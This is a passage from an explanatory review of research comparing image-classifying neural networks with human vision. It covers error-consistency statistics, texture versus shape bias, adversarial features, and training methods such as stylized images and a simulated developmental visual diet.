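The benchmark reports three comparisons with people: the difference in accuracy, the raw agreement, and κ. To get a network's overall κ, one averages over the people who saw a given condition (one alteration at one strength), then over the conditions in a set, and finally over the 17 sets. Conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time don't count, since there is little sense in matching guesses. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give the average κ between two people as 0.43. They also calculated the highest average that any set of answers could achieve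 with these participants, which is 0.674. It can be higher than the human figure because people differ from one another in idiosyncratic ways, and an observer that always went with the majority would agree with each of them more than they agree among themselves. (*LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of distorted images, uses the same statistic and reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people.)

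The short display and the mask make the comparison with networks fairer, but they also limit the benchmark to errors people make at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time. For example, someone who mistakes a bear for a dog after seeing a photograph for a fifth of a second might recognize the bear if they could look longer.

A person who checks a network's mistake afterwards can look for as long as they like, so an error that matches people's first impressions could still puzzle them on a second look. Lengthening the display wouldn't easily fix this. Wolff and colleagues expect that people would then make fewer errors, which makes κ unreliable, and that a larger share of those errors would be random slips, such as lapses of attention or misplaced clicks. People would also move their eyes around the picture, and the test would measure reasoning as well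 as perception.

### How many trials a ranking needs

In the example of 100 pictures, one more shared error would raise κ from 0.31 to 0.38. Scores this sensitive need error bars, but for several years researchers mostly published them without any.

Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. They drew pictures at random from the existing record, allowing repeats, until they had a new record of the same length, and then computed κ again. They repeated this many times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. They also used the copying model to simulate pairs of observers whose true κ was 0.5. With 400 trials (a single condition in the benchmark has between 160 and 640 images), the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap the benchmark had found between people and networks. For very accurate observers, the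 estimates were also too low on average, because a small sample may contain none of an observer's errors, and κ is then zero.

Averaging over many conditions helps, and the benchmark's main finding still holds: people agree with one another more than any of the 52 networks agrees with them, by more than sampling noise can explain. The intervals measure only that noise, so they don't remove the advantage that pairs of people have from being similarly accurate. The order of the networks is much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped its neighbour's. When Klein and colleagues ranked the networks again in each resampled version of the data, the rank correlation with the original order, Kendall's τ, averaged 0.88. This statistic is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order on average. The broad order is fairly stable,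 but a claim that one network has just overtaken another usually isn't reliable.

They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and includes error consistency among its tests. One network was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score doesn't store the networks' individual answers, so the researchers had to simulate these intervals using assumed accuracies, which makes them rougher than the intervals for model-vs-human.

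They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer and choosing pictures that observers get right about 75% of the time, and never more than 90%. κ would be easiest to interpret if people were right exactly half the time, because the correction for unequal accuracy then disappears, but people lose motivation when a task is too hard. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so with 1,000 trials the interval for a single pair of observers would narrow from 0.2 to about 0.13. That is narrow enough to tell a network from a person if the gap is 0.2, but far too wide to distinguish two networks that differ by 0.02.

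### Which wrong answer

κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students get the same question wrong, this may only mean that it was hard, whereas if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they probably share a misunderstanding.

Suppose the six pictures below are the ones that the person and the model both missed in the earlier example, and that a second model missed exactly the same pictures as the first model.

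| Picture | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog | dog | oven |
| Bear | dog | dog | oven |
| Car | truck | truck | bottle |
| Truck | car | car | oven |
| Bird | airplane | airplane | bottle |
| Knife | bottle | clock | clock |

Both models have a κ of 0.31 with the person. Model A gives the same wrong answer as the person five times out of six, and Model B never does.

Xu and colleagues propose misclassification agreement to measure this difference. It uses the same formula as κ, but only for the pictures that both observers misclassified. The observed share is the fraction of these pictures to which both gave the same wrong label. The expected share is the sum, over all labels, of the fraction of these pictures to which one observer gave the label times the fraction to which the other did. For Model A, the observed share is 0.83 and the expected share is 0.19, so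 the score is 0.79. For Model B, the observed share is 0 and the expected share is 0.06, so the score is −0.06.

The six pictures also illustrate the measure's weakness, which is that it discards most of the data. When both observers are accurate, they share few errors, so the score depends on a few pictures. When the pictures are barely recognisable, the observers share many errors, but many of those are guesses. On 14 of the benchmark's image sets, Xu and colleagues found many pairs of observers with a high κ but low agreement on the label, mostly where accuracy was low, and others with a low κ but high agreement, mostly where accuracy was high. On the repainted photographs, two people agreed on the wrong label less often than most pairs of networks did. A low score between a network and a person is therefore hard to interpret without the score between two people on the same pictures.

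Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made that comparison after sorting the benchmark's conditions by how much each lowered human accuracy. In 11 of the 65 altered conditions, people did no better than chance, and their agreement with one another was also very low. On the mildly altered pictures, which are more informative, several networks agreed with people on the wrong label nearly as much as people agree with each other, but their κ with people stayed below the κ between people. It seems that these networks tend to make the kind of confusion a person would make, but on different pictures.

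A confusion matrix shows which categories an observer mistakes for which others. It has a row for each true category and a column for each answer, so the cell in the "cat" row and the "dog" column counts the cats that the observer called dogs. Researchers can compare two matrices even if the observers saw different pictures, so they can use old experiments for which only the totals remain. One measure in the 2024 study by Xu and colleagues leaves out the correct answers, turns each row into a distribution of wrong answers, and computes how far apart the two observers' distributions are. However, a confusion matrix doesn't record which pictures an observer got wrong. If a person and a network each call five cats dogs, that cell is the same in both matrices even if they mistook different cats.

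Confusion matrices also show the direction of an error, since an observer may often mistake cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured these one-way confusions for people and networks on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion. People confused 71% of the 120 pairs formed by 16 categories more in one direction than in the other, with an average difference of about 4 percentage points. Networks did so for 54% of the pairs, with an average difference of 14 points. The networks' errors tended to collect in a few categories.

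People's one-way confusions may involve so many pairs partly because of the method. A pair counts as one-way if the two rates differ at all, so a single misclick can be enough. The difference in strength is harder to dismiss, at least for networks with ordinary training. Caglar and colleagues also tested networks trained on distorted pictures, some on a single distortion and others on a mixture of noise. These networks' one-way confusions were no stronger than people's, but still involved only 50 to 58% of the pairs. On an overall score for asymmetry, these networks were statistically indistinguishable from people.

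## Why ordinary training favours small, local detail

Training rewards networks only for correct labels, which is the usual explanation for why they rely on cues that people ignore. If fur predicts "cat" as well as a cat's outline does, adjusting the network to use fur raises the probability of "cat" just as much as adjusting it to use the outline. Researchers worked out most of this explanation between 2018 and 2020, and parts of it have changed with newer networks.

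### How far small patches go

The explanation holds only if small details predict labels well. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by building networks that can use only small details. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters, which combine neighbouring points, with 1-by-1 filters, which process each point separately. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every class from each small square patch, then averages the scores over all patches. Patch position doesn't affect the result, so an image of five separate wheels gives more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

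Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets with three patch sizes, first on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then on their repainted versions. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-by-9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-by-17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-by-33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
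| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A 9-by-9 patch holds 81 of a picture's roughly 50,000 pixels. The network pools many such patches, but 70% is still remarkable for a network that ignores where the patches are. The second column shows that this success depends on the original surfaces in the photographs. Once repainting replaces them, small patches contain little information about the label, and only the network that can combine distant parts still does well.

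A BagNet only adds up scores from image patches, so researchers can trace each answer to the patches behind it. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up. A BagNet labelled one picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because it also showed pieces of green cucumber, whose edges look like an apple's. Local features can therefore produce mistakes that people understand once somebody points to the patch responsible, although in most networks that patch is harder to find.

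BagNets show that local detail is nearly enough for ImageNet, but ordinary networks may also use other information. The best evidence that some rely almost entirely on local detail comes from VGG-16. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, keeping local patterns but destroying the layout, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also hid several patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate losses of evidence add up to the joint loss if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks, which combine information over longer distances.

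### Data, objective or architecture

A preference for local detail could come from the network's design, the task it learns, or the pictures it learns from. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) varied these separately in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

In one test of whether CNNs have trouble learning shape, researchers used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data and training. So these designs don't prevent a network from using shape when the labels require it.

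The training images mattered most, including the way researchers alter them. In the standard procedure, the network receives a random rectangle from each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area and resized to a square. One crop of a cat may contain the head and another only the flank, but both are labelled "cat". The outline changes or is missing from crop to crop, while nearly every crop contains fur, so fur is the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the other three networks they tried. However, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, which helps explain why people use random crops.

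The researchers then added alterations that make fine detail and colour less reliable, applying each to a random half of the training pictures. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shapes named | Textures named | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
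| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to three quarters of pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of shapes named more than tripled, so this gain in shape bias doesn't come only from worse recognition of texture. Colour distortion and blur did not lower accuracy on ImageNet, but the later steps did.

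The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. This may be because a texture that looks the same at every angle is useless for judging rotation. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same picture, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's higher shape bias probably comes from the alterations. Changing the architecture by replacing every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention, in which the picture's content helps determine how the network combines nearby points, made little difference to shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

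Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks extract more information about shape than they use in their answers. They froze a trained AlexNet and fitted a simple classifier to the responses of its last convolutional layer. This classifier identified the shape category of 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture category of 65.6%. Accuracy for shape dropped through the later layers, which produce the final answer.

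### Predictive features that people can't see

Fur and fingers are at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks also use features that predict labels on new images but that people can't perceive. For a problem with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for image x. The feature is useful if

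average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a feature averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and an invisible change to the pixels can move it by 1. The feature is useful on unaltered images, but in the worst case the averages become −0.7 for cats and +0.7 for dogs, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training takes account only of the averages for unaltered images. On this view, adversarial examples result from a network's reliance on real but fragile patterns in the data.

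The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The researchers took each training picture, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "frog". They computed a very small change that made a trained network classify the picture as a frog, and relabelled it "frog", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

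With randomly chosen labels, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A harder version shifted the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong, but the new network still got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for the fixed rule. The invisible changes must have carried information that also holds for unaltered pictures.

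The results have held up well, but researchers disagree about what they mean. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments from other researchers, some of whom repeated the experiments, and reported no failed replications.

The small changes might contain faint traces of visible features, which a network could add up over thousands of pictures. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier restricted to ten robust features. The classifier got 23.5% of ordinary pictures right after training on the randomly relabelled pictures, so such traces explain part of the random-relabelling result. It got only 6.8% right, worse than guessing, after training on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The fixed-rule version is therefore the stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

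Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing to learn. He computed changes to pictures that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the usual kind. A network trained on the changed pictures with the fixed-rule labels got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right. Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not remove the ones that do.

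Nakkiran's repetition of the original experiment also shows that a network doesn't always follow the invisible features more often than the visible content. With one way of limiting the size of the changes, the new network followed the invisible features for 33.2% of test pictures and the visible content for 27.3%. With another, it followed the invisible features for 23.7% and the visible content for 40.4%.

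Later work suggests that adversarial examples exploit both predictive features and bugs peculiar to one network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the relabelling results, then sorted adversarial examples by whether they also changed the answers of four other networks with the same design and training. The weakest attacks relied heavily on bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered predictive features. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, whereas for examples built not to fool other networks, the attacked network returned to the correct answer 86% of the time.

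*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the invisible features respond to small pieces of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network's evidence is less alien than it seems, though a person still couldn't see it change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives a reason to think the features are useful because of training on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues made one set of CIFAR-10 pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly fragile ones, then used SimCLR to train networks on each set without labels. The robust set gave 79% of the accuracy that SimCLR achieved with the original pictures, and the fragile set only 43%. They call the fragile features shortcuts, which help with one kind of training and are much less useful for others.

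### A wider band of frequencies

If networks use detail that people don't, disturbing that detail should lower networks' accuracy but not people's. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* using critical band masking, a method from hearing research. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one of seven bands of spatial frequencies. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. For each band, they estimated how much noise reduced accuracy on the 16 categories to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the person or network depends on that band. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and measured its width.

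For 14 people, the curve was 1.00 octave wide, close to what earlier studies had found for reading letters. For the 76 networks, the width ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People depended on frequencies spanning a factor of two, and networks on frequencies spanning a factor of between 5 and 63. Noise outside the human band can therefore make a network misclassify a picture that people still recognise easily.

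The networks' band extended beyond the human one in both directions, so this finding doesn't fit the simple account that people use coarse structure and networks use fine detail. The human band also isn't especially coarse. The researchers place its usual centre at 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that means light and dark stripes that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels, which is about the size of detail that contours need.

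Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks, and width, centre and sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. These are correlations, and Subramanian and colleagues say further experiments are needed to find out whether the band causes the difference. The widths of adversarially trained networks also call for some caution. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that these networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise, so a fixed threshold of 50% puts them at a disadvantage. They also object that the original test used only a few images per condition.

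### What newer networks have changed

Hermann and colleagues found that architecture matters little, but they tested a narrow range of designs. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared 624 networks trained on ImageNet, including many transformers, and found shape biases from about 10% to 60%. More accurate networks tended to have a higher shape bias, and the most accurate one had the highest. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that special measures to promote shape may therefore be unnecessary. But the correlation was only 0.45, so accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in shape bias, and there was no significant correlation among standard vision transformers.

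The trend reverses when the architecture stays the same. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, and the more accurate ones had a lower shape bias. Two versions with modern training recipes had shape biases of 0.13 and 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the original. Better architectures seem to extract more shape, but for a given architecture, the training recipes that give the highest accuracy still produce models that favour texture on cue-conflict images.

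The grid-shuffling experiment, in which a modern training recipe brought ResNet-50 much closer to people, does not necessarily contradict this. Burgert and colleagues found that ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle, slightly more than the modern ResNet-50, but a network can keep its accuracy simply by using features smaller than the pieces, as a BagNet with 9-pixel patches would. The modern ResNet-50 also kept most of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture, so it can probably use several cues and may still rely more on texture when cues conflict. ConvMixer and the EfficientNet and MobileNet families lacked this flexibility and still depended strongly on local shape, despite up-to-date training.

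## Steering through the training images

Hermann and colleagues found that the training images have more effect on which cues a network uses than its architecture or training task does. If so, the most direct way to make a network rely on shape is to change the images it learns from. Researchers have tried making texture useless, adding outlines, removing fine detail, and showing simplified pictures before ordinary ones. Most of these methods make networks more accurate on distorted pictures, and many also raise shape bias, but it is much less clear that the higher shape bias causes the improvement.

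### Repainted photographs

The best-known set of altered training images is Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues made it by repainting every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur roughly keeps its outline, but its fur is replaced by brush strokes that could appear on any other class of object. Texture therefore no longer predicts the label, so using it doesn't help a network during training.

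A network trained on such pictures might do well on the cue-conflict test only because the test pictures were also made by style transfer. To reduce this risk, the researchers used a different style-transfer method for the training set. This method was also fast enough to process more than a million photographs.

Training on the repainted photographs raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. The researchers therefore also trained networks on both kinds of picture, then trained some of them further (fine-tuning) on ordinary photographs alone. The last column of the table gives the error score (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

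| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs | 76.72% | 73.8 |

The fine-tuned network was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ImageNet and worked better as the basis of an object detector (75.1 against 70.7 on the usual score). But the 81% shape bias was measured on the network in the second row, which is 16 points less accurate. Fine-tuning also undid more than half of the improvement on corrupted pictures, which suggests that the network relies again on some of its old cues. The small gain in accuracy may come from having far more training than the standard network, since the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it for 45 passes through the combined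 set, and then fine-tuned it for 60 more.

Despite its high shape bias, the network in the second row did no better overall on corrupted pictures than the standard one. Its error was 8 to 11 points lower than the standard network's for the three kinds of noise, but 14 points higher for out-of-focus blur and 22 points higher for changes in brightness. This is partly because it also makes more errors on clean pictures. On the 16 everyday categories, where it was only a few percent behind on clean pictures, it beat the standard network on almost every distortion and came close to human accuracy.

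Blur was again the exception. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network relies on sharp edges. If so, the network learned to recognize shape from thin outlines, like the pencil outline of the cat, which a strong blur erases. Making a network prefer shape doesn't necessarily make it prefer coarse structure.

Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, tried the same method on four smaller datasets: dice, cats and dogs, 120 dog breeds, and 101 kinds of food. A ResNet-34 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures of dice classified 99.8% of the repainted dice correctly, compared with 50.7% for one trained only on ordinary pictures. The model trained on both still classified nearly all the ordinary dice correctly.

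With the mixed training, the share of ordinary pictures with the correct label among the network's top five answers fell from 94.6% to 92.6% for dog breeds and from 92.9% to 89.7% for food. Brochu recovered some of the loss by adding a penalty during training whenever the network's internal responses revealed whether a picture was repainted, but accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed below that of ordinary training. One would expect this if texture and colour are sometimes the right cues. Shape is enough to tell how many faces a die has, but the food collection includes five kinds of soup, and bowls of different soups have much the same outline.

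### Borrowed textures, edges and blur

Training on images repainted in the style of random paintings teaches a network to ignore texture. Shape-texture debiased training, which Yingwei Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, teaches it to use both shape and texture. This method repaints each object with the surface of another object and trains the network to give both labels, so a cat with elephant skin would count as both a cat and an elephant.

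Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, objected that neither kind of repainting explicitly rewards a network for recognising shape, and that both take a lot of computing. Their alternative combines two photographs. They extract the edges from the first with a simple filter. They cut the second into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffle the pieces, which keeps its textures but breaks up its objects. They then overlay the two images and label the result with the class of the first photograph. The shuffled picture gets 80% of the weight on average, so the network has to find a faint outline among many stray edges. Half of the pictures in each training step are ordinary photographs.

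The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The third column shows how often the network named an object from its edges alone.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Edge drawings named | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.8% | 13.8% | 76.4% | 75.0 |
| Shape-texture debiased | 23.1% | 22.5% | 76.9% | 67.5 |
| Edges over shuffled pictures | 23.5% | 35.6% | 77.1% | 58.5 |

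Neither method reduced accuracy. The edge method raised the accuracy of vision transformers by up to six points, though part of that gain may come from the 20,000 extra training steps these networks received after ordinary training.

The corruption error fell considerably, but the shape bias hardly changed. Tripathi and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test favours networks trained on style-transferred pictures, and they prefer a measure based on a network's internal responses. It compares pictures of the same kind of object in different styles and estimates what share of the responses encodes shape. Networks with a higher share tended to do better on corrupted pictures, and the researchers conclude that better encoding of shape is the main cause of the improvement.

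I doubt the evidence is strong enough for this. In ResNet-50, the share of responses that encode shape rose only from 17.0% to 19.5%. The network got much better at naming edge drawings, but it had been trained on edges. Its accuracy on silhouettes, which also show an object's outline but look nothing like the training pictures, stayed at 54.4%. The results fit equally well with the idea that training on strange, cluttered pictures makes a network harder to confuse.

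Blur is a simpler way to remove fine detail. Several groups, including Jang and Tong in 2024, have trained networks on blurred pictures and found that they cope better with degraded images. But blurring the training images does little for shape bias. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, adding blur to half of the training pictures raised it by about 5 points, and a later study that blurred pictures heavily at the start of training and gradually less found a rise from 0.34 to 0.41. One reason may be that blur weakens contours along with texture. (Blurring the pictures that a finished network has to classify is a different method, with different results.)

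### Shape or variety

Alternatively, these methods may work as data augmentation, which means altering training pictures to make them more varied. A network that has seen zebras in many styles may recognize a noisy picture of a zebra because it has learned to tolerate changes in appearance, whether or not it pays more attention to shape. A higher shape bias would then be a side effect.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by raising shape bias without adding variety in style. They trained each ResNet-18 network on 20 ImageNet classes, first with one kind of altered picture and then with a combination of altered and ordinary ones. The altered pictures were edge maps (white lines on black, with no texture), repainted photographs, repainted edge maps, or repainted edge maps blended half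 and half with the original photograph.

All the networks classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly, so differences in accuracy on these photographs can't explain the results. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, the shape bias calculated from these counts, and the network's accuracy on pictures with the same 15 kinds of corruption as before.

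| First trained on | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

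The most important result is that the network trained on edge maps (third row) named four times as many shapes as the ordinary network but did slightly worse on corrupted pictures. The network that did best on corrupted pictures (last row) named fewer shapes than any other except the ordinary one. All the networks that did clearly better than the ordinary one had trained on repainted pictures of some kind.

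Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in style makes the networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They judge shape bias by the number of shape answers, which makes the last network look only weakly biased towards shape. By the usual formula, its shape bias is 63%, nearly three times that of the ordinary network. So the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, but the edge-map result doesn't depend on the measure. It also held for a ResNet-50, and in further experiments with 200 classes, the network with the most shape answers was again not the most robust.

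Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs from the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as repainting them in the style of paintings. The benefit seems to come from a large change in appearance that still leaves the picture looking somewhat like a photograph.

Edge maps may teach a peculiar kind of shape. Noise adds false edges and blur removes real ones, so a network that depends on thin lines might fail on corrupted pictures for that reason alone. The experiment therefore shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, but a different kind of shape feature might still help. The experiment also didn't test whether the remaining errors are more like people's, which would require a measure such as κ.

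In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze all of its filters, and adjusted only the settings that scale and shift the filters' responses. Adjusting these settings on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on blurred pictures from 43% to 77%. Using repainted photographs instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 cue-conflict images. The filters could evidently already detect shape, but the network gave the result little weight. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that a simple classifier could identify an object's shape from the inner layers of a texture-biased AlexNet. A large rise in shape bias may therefore mean that a network has learned to rely on features it already had.

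### A simulated infancy

Newborns see much less detail, contrast and colour than adults. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this by degrading the training pictures heavily at first and then less and less. This is closer to how people learn to see than training on repainted photographs or edge maps. They collected measurements of the three abilities from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each. The curves determine how much detail, contrast and colour a picture keeps at each simulated age.

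The researchers blur the pictures to imitate poor acuity. A person with 20/600 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for normal sight. For colour, they mix the picture with a grey copy, whose share falls with age.

Contrast takes more work. A program first breaks the picture down into striped patterns of different widths and directions, each with its own strength (a Fourier transform). It then deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

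threshold = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and C is contrast sensitivity, from 0 to 1, at an age of t months. The constant β sets the threshold at birth. In one version β is 0.0001, so if C is 0, only patterns with at least a ten-thousandth of P_max remain. The threshold falls as C grows, and falls faster once t exceeds λ, which is 150 months in the same version. Unlike blur, this step can keep a fine pattern if it is strong and remove a coarse one if it is faint.

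Lu and colleagues made three versions of the schedule, in which one pass through the training pictures counts as one, two or four months of the simulated child's growth. The fewer months per pass, the slower the schedule and the longer the network trains on degraded pictures. The main results are for ResNet-50 networks trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle one raised shape bias to 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest, chosen to favour shape over accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.90. These figures are medians over the 16 categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with the averages in other studies. Adults score about 0.96 and children aged four to six about 0.88.

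Shape bias also rose when they trained on ImageNet or on a smaller version of ecoset, when they used eight other architectures, including transformers, and when the networks learned without labels. The bias appeared early, at a simulated age of about 20 months, and stayed high as the pictures became sharper. With Stylized-ImageNet, by contrast, later training on ordinary photographs undid much of the gain on corrupted pictures.

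#### Which part of the schedule matters

Lu and colleagues trained more networks with only some of the three limits. The contrast limit alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three together. Blur alone produced 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44. Each figure comes from a single trained network. The researchers suggest that the strong patterns in a picture carry the overall structure of objects, while the weak ones mostly carry texture, even at low spatial frequencies. That would explain why blur has so little effect, since it removes fine contours but keeps coarse, faint texture.

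They also checked whether the schedule works only because it is a good set of augmentations. As a control, they trained a network on the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour, but in random order. From a simulated age of 20 months onwards, its shape bias stayed below that of the network trained in order, so the order explains at least part of the effect. The control doesn't show that relying on shape made the networks more robust, however, since changing the order might have affected shape bias and robustness separately.

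Lu and colleagues avoided small crops for all their networks. Hermann and colleagues had found that this alone tends to raise shape bias. Since all the networks shared this choice, it can't explain the difference between them, but we don't know how well the schedule would work with the standard crops.

#### Hidden shapes, distortions and attacks

Results on IllusionBench suggest that the rise in shape bias is not just a quirk of the cue-conflict images. This test contains 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose parts are arranged to form a shape, such as a cat or a teapot. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave a label that matched the hidden shape for 8.7% of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures did so for 14.3%, although such networks do very well on the cue-conflict test. The network trained on the slowest schedule reached 36.2%. It still missed nearly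 two thirds of the shapes, which people find easily, but its higher score is good evidence that its training method teaches something about overall arrangement that style transfer doesn't.

Shape recognition trades off against accuracy here too. The fastest schedule didn't reduce accuracy on ecoset, but with it the network found only 16.4% of the hidden shapes.

The networks trained on the schedule did much better than ordinary ones on distorted pictures. Lu and colleagues tested 16 distortions at five strengths. At the high strengths, the middle version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for image-quality problems such as heavy compression and missing pixels. As pictures became more blurred, the middle version's accuracy fell about as fast as that of 20 people in an earlier experiment.

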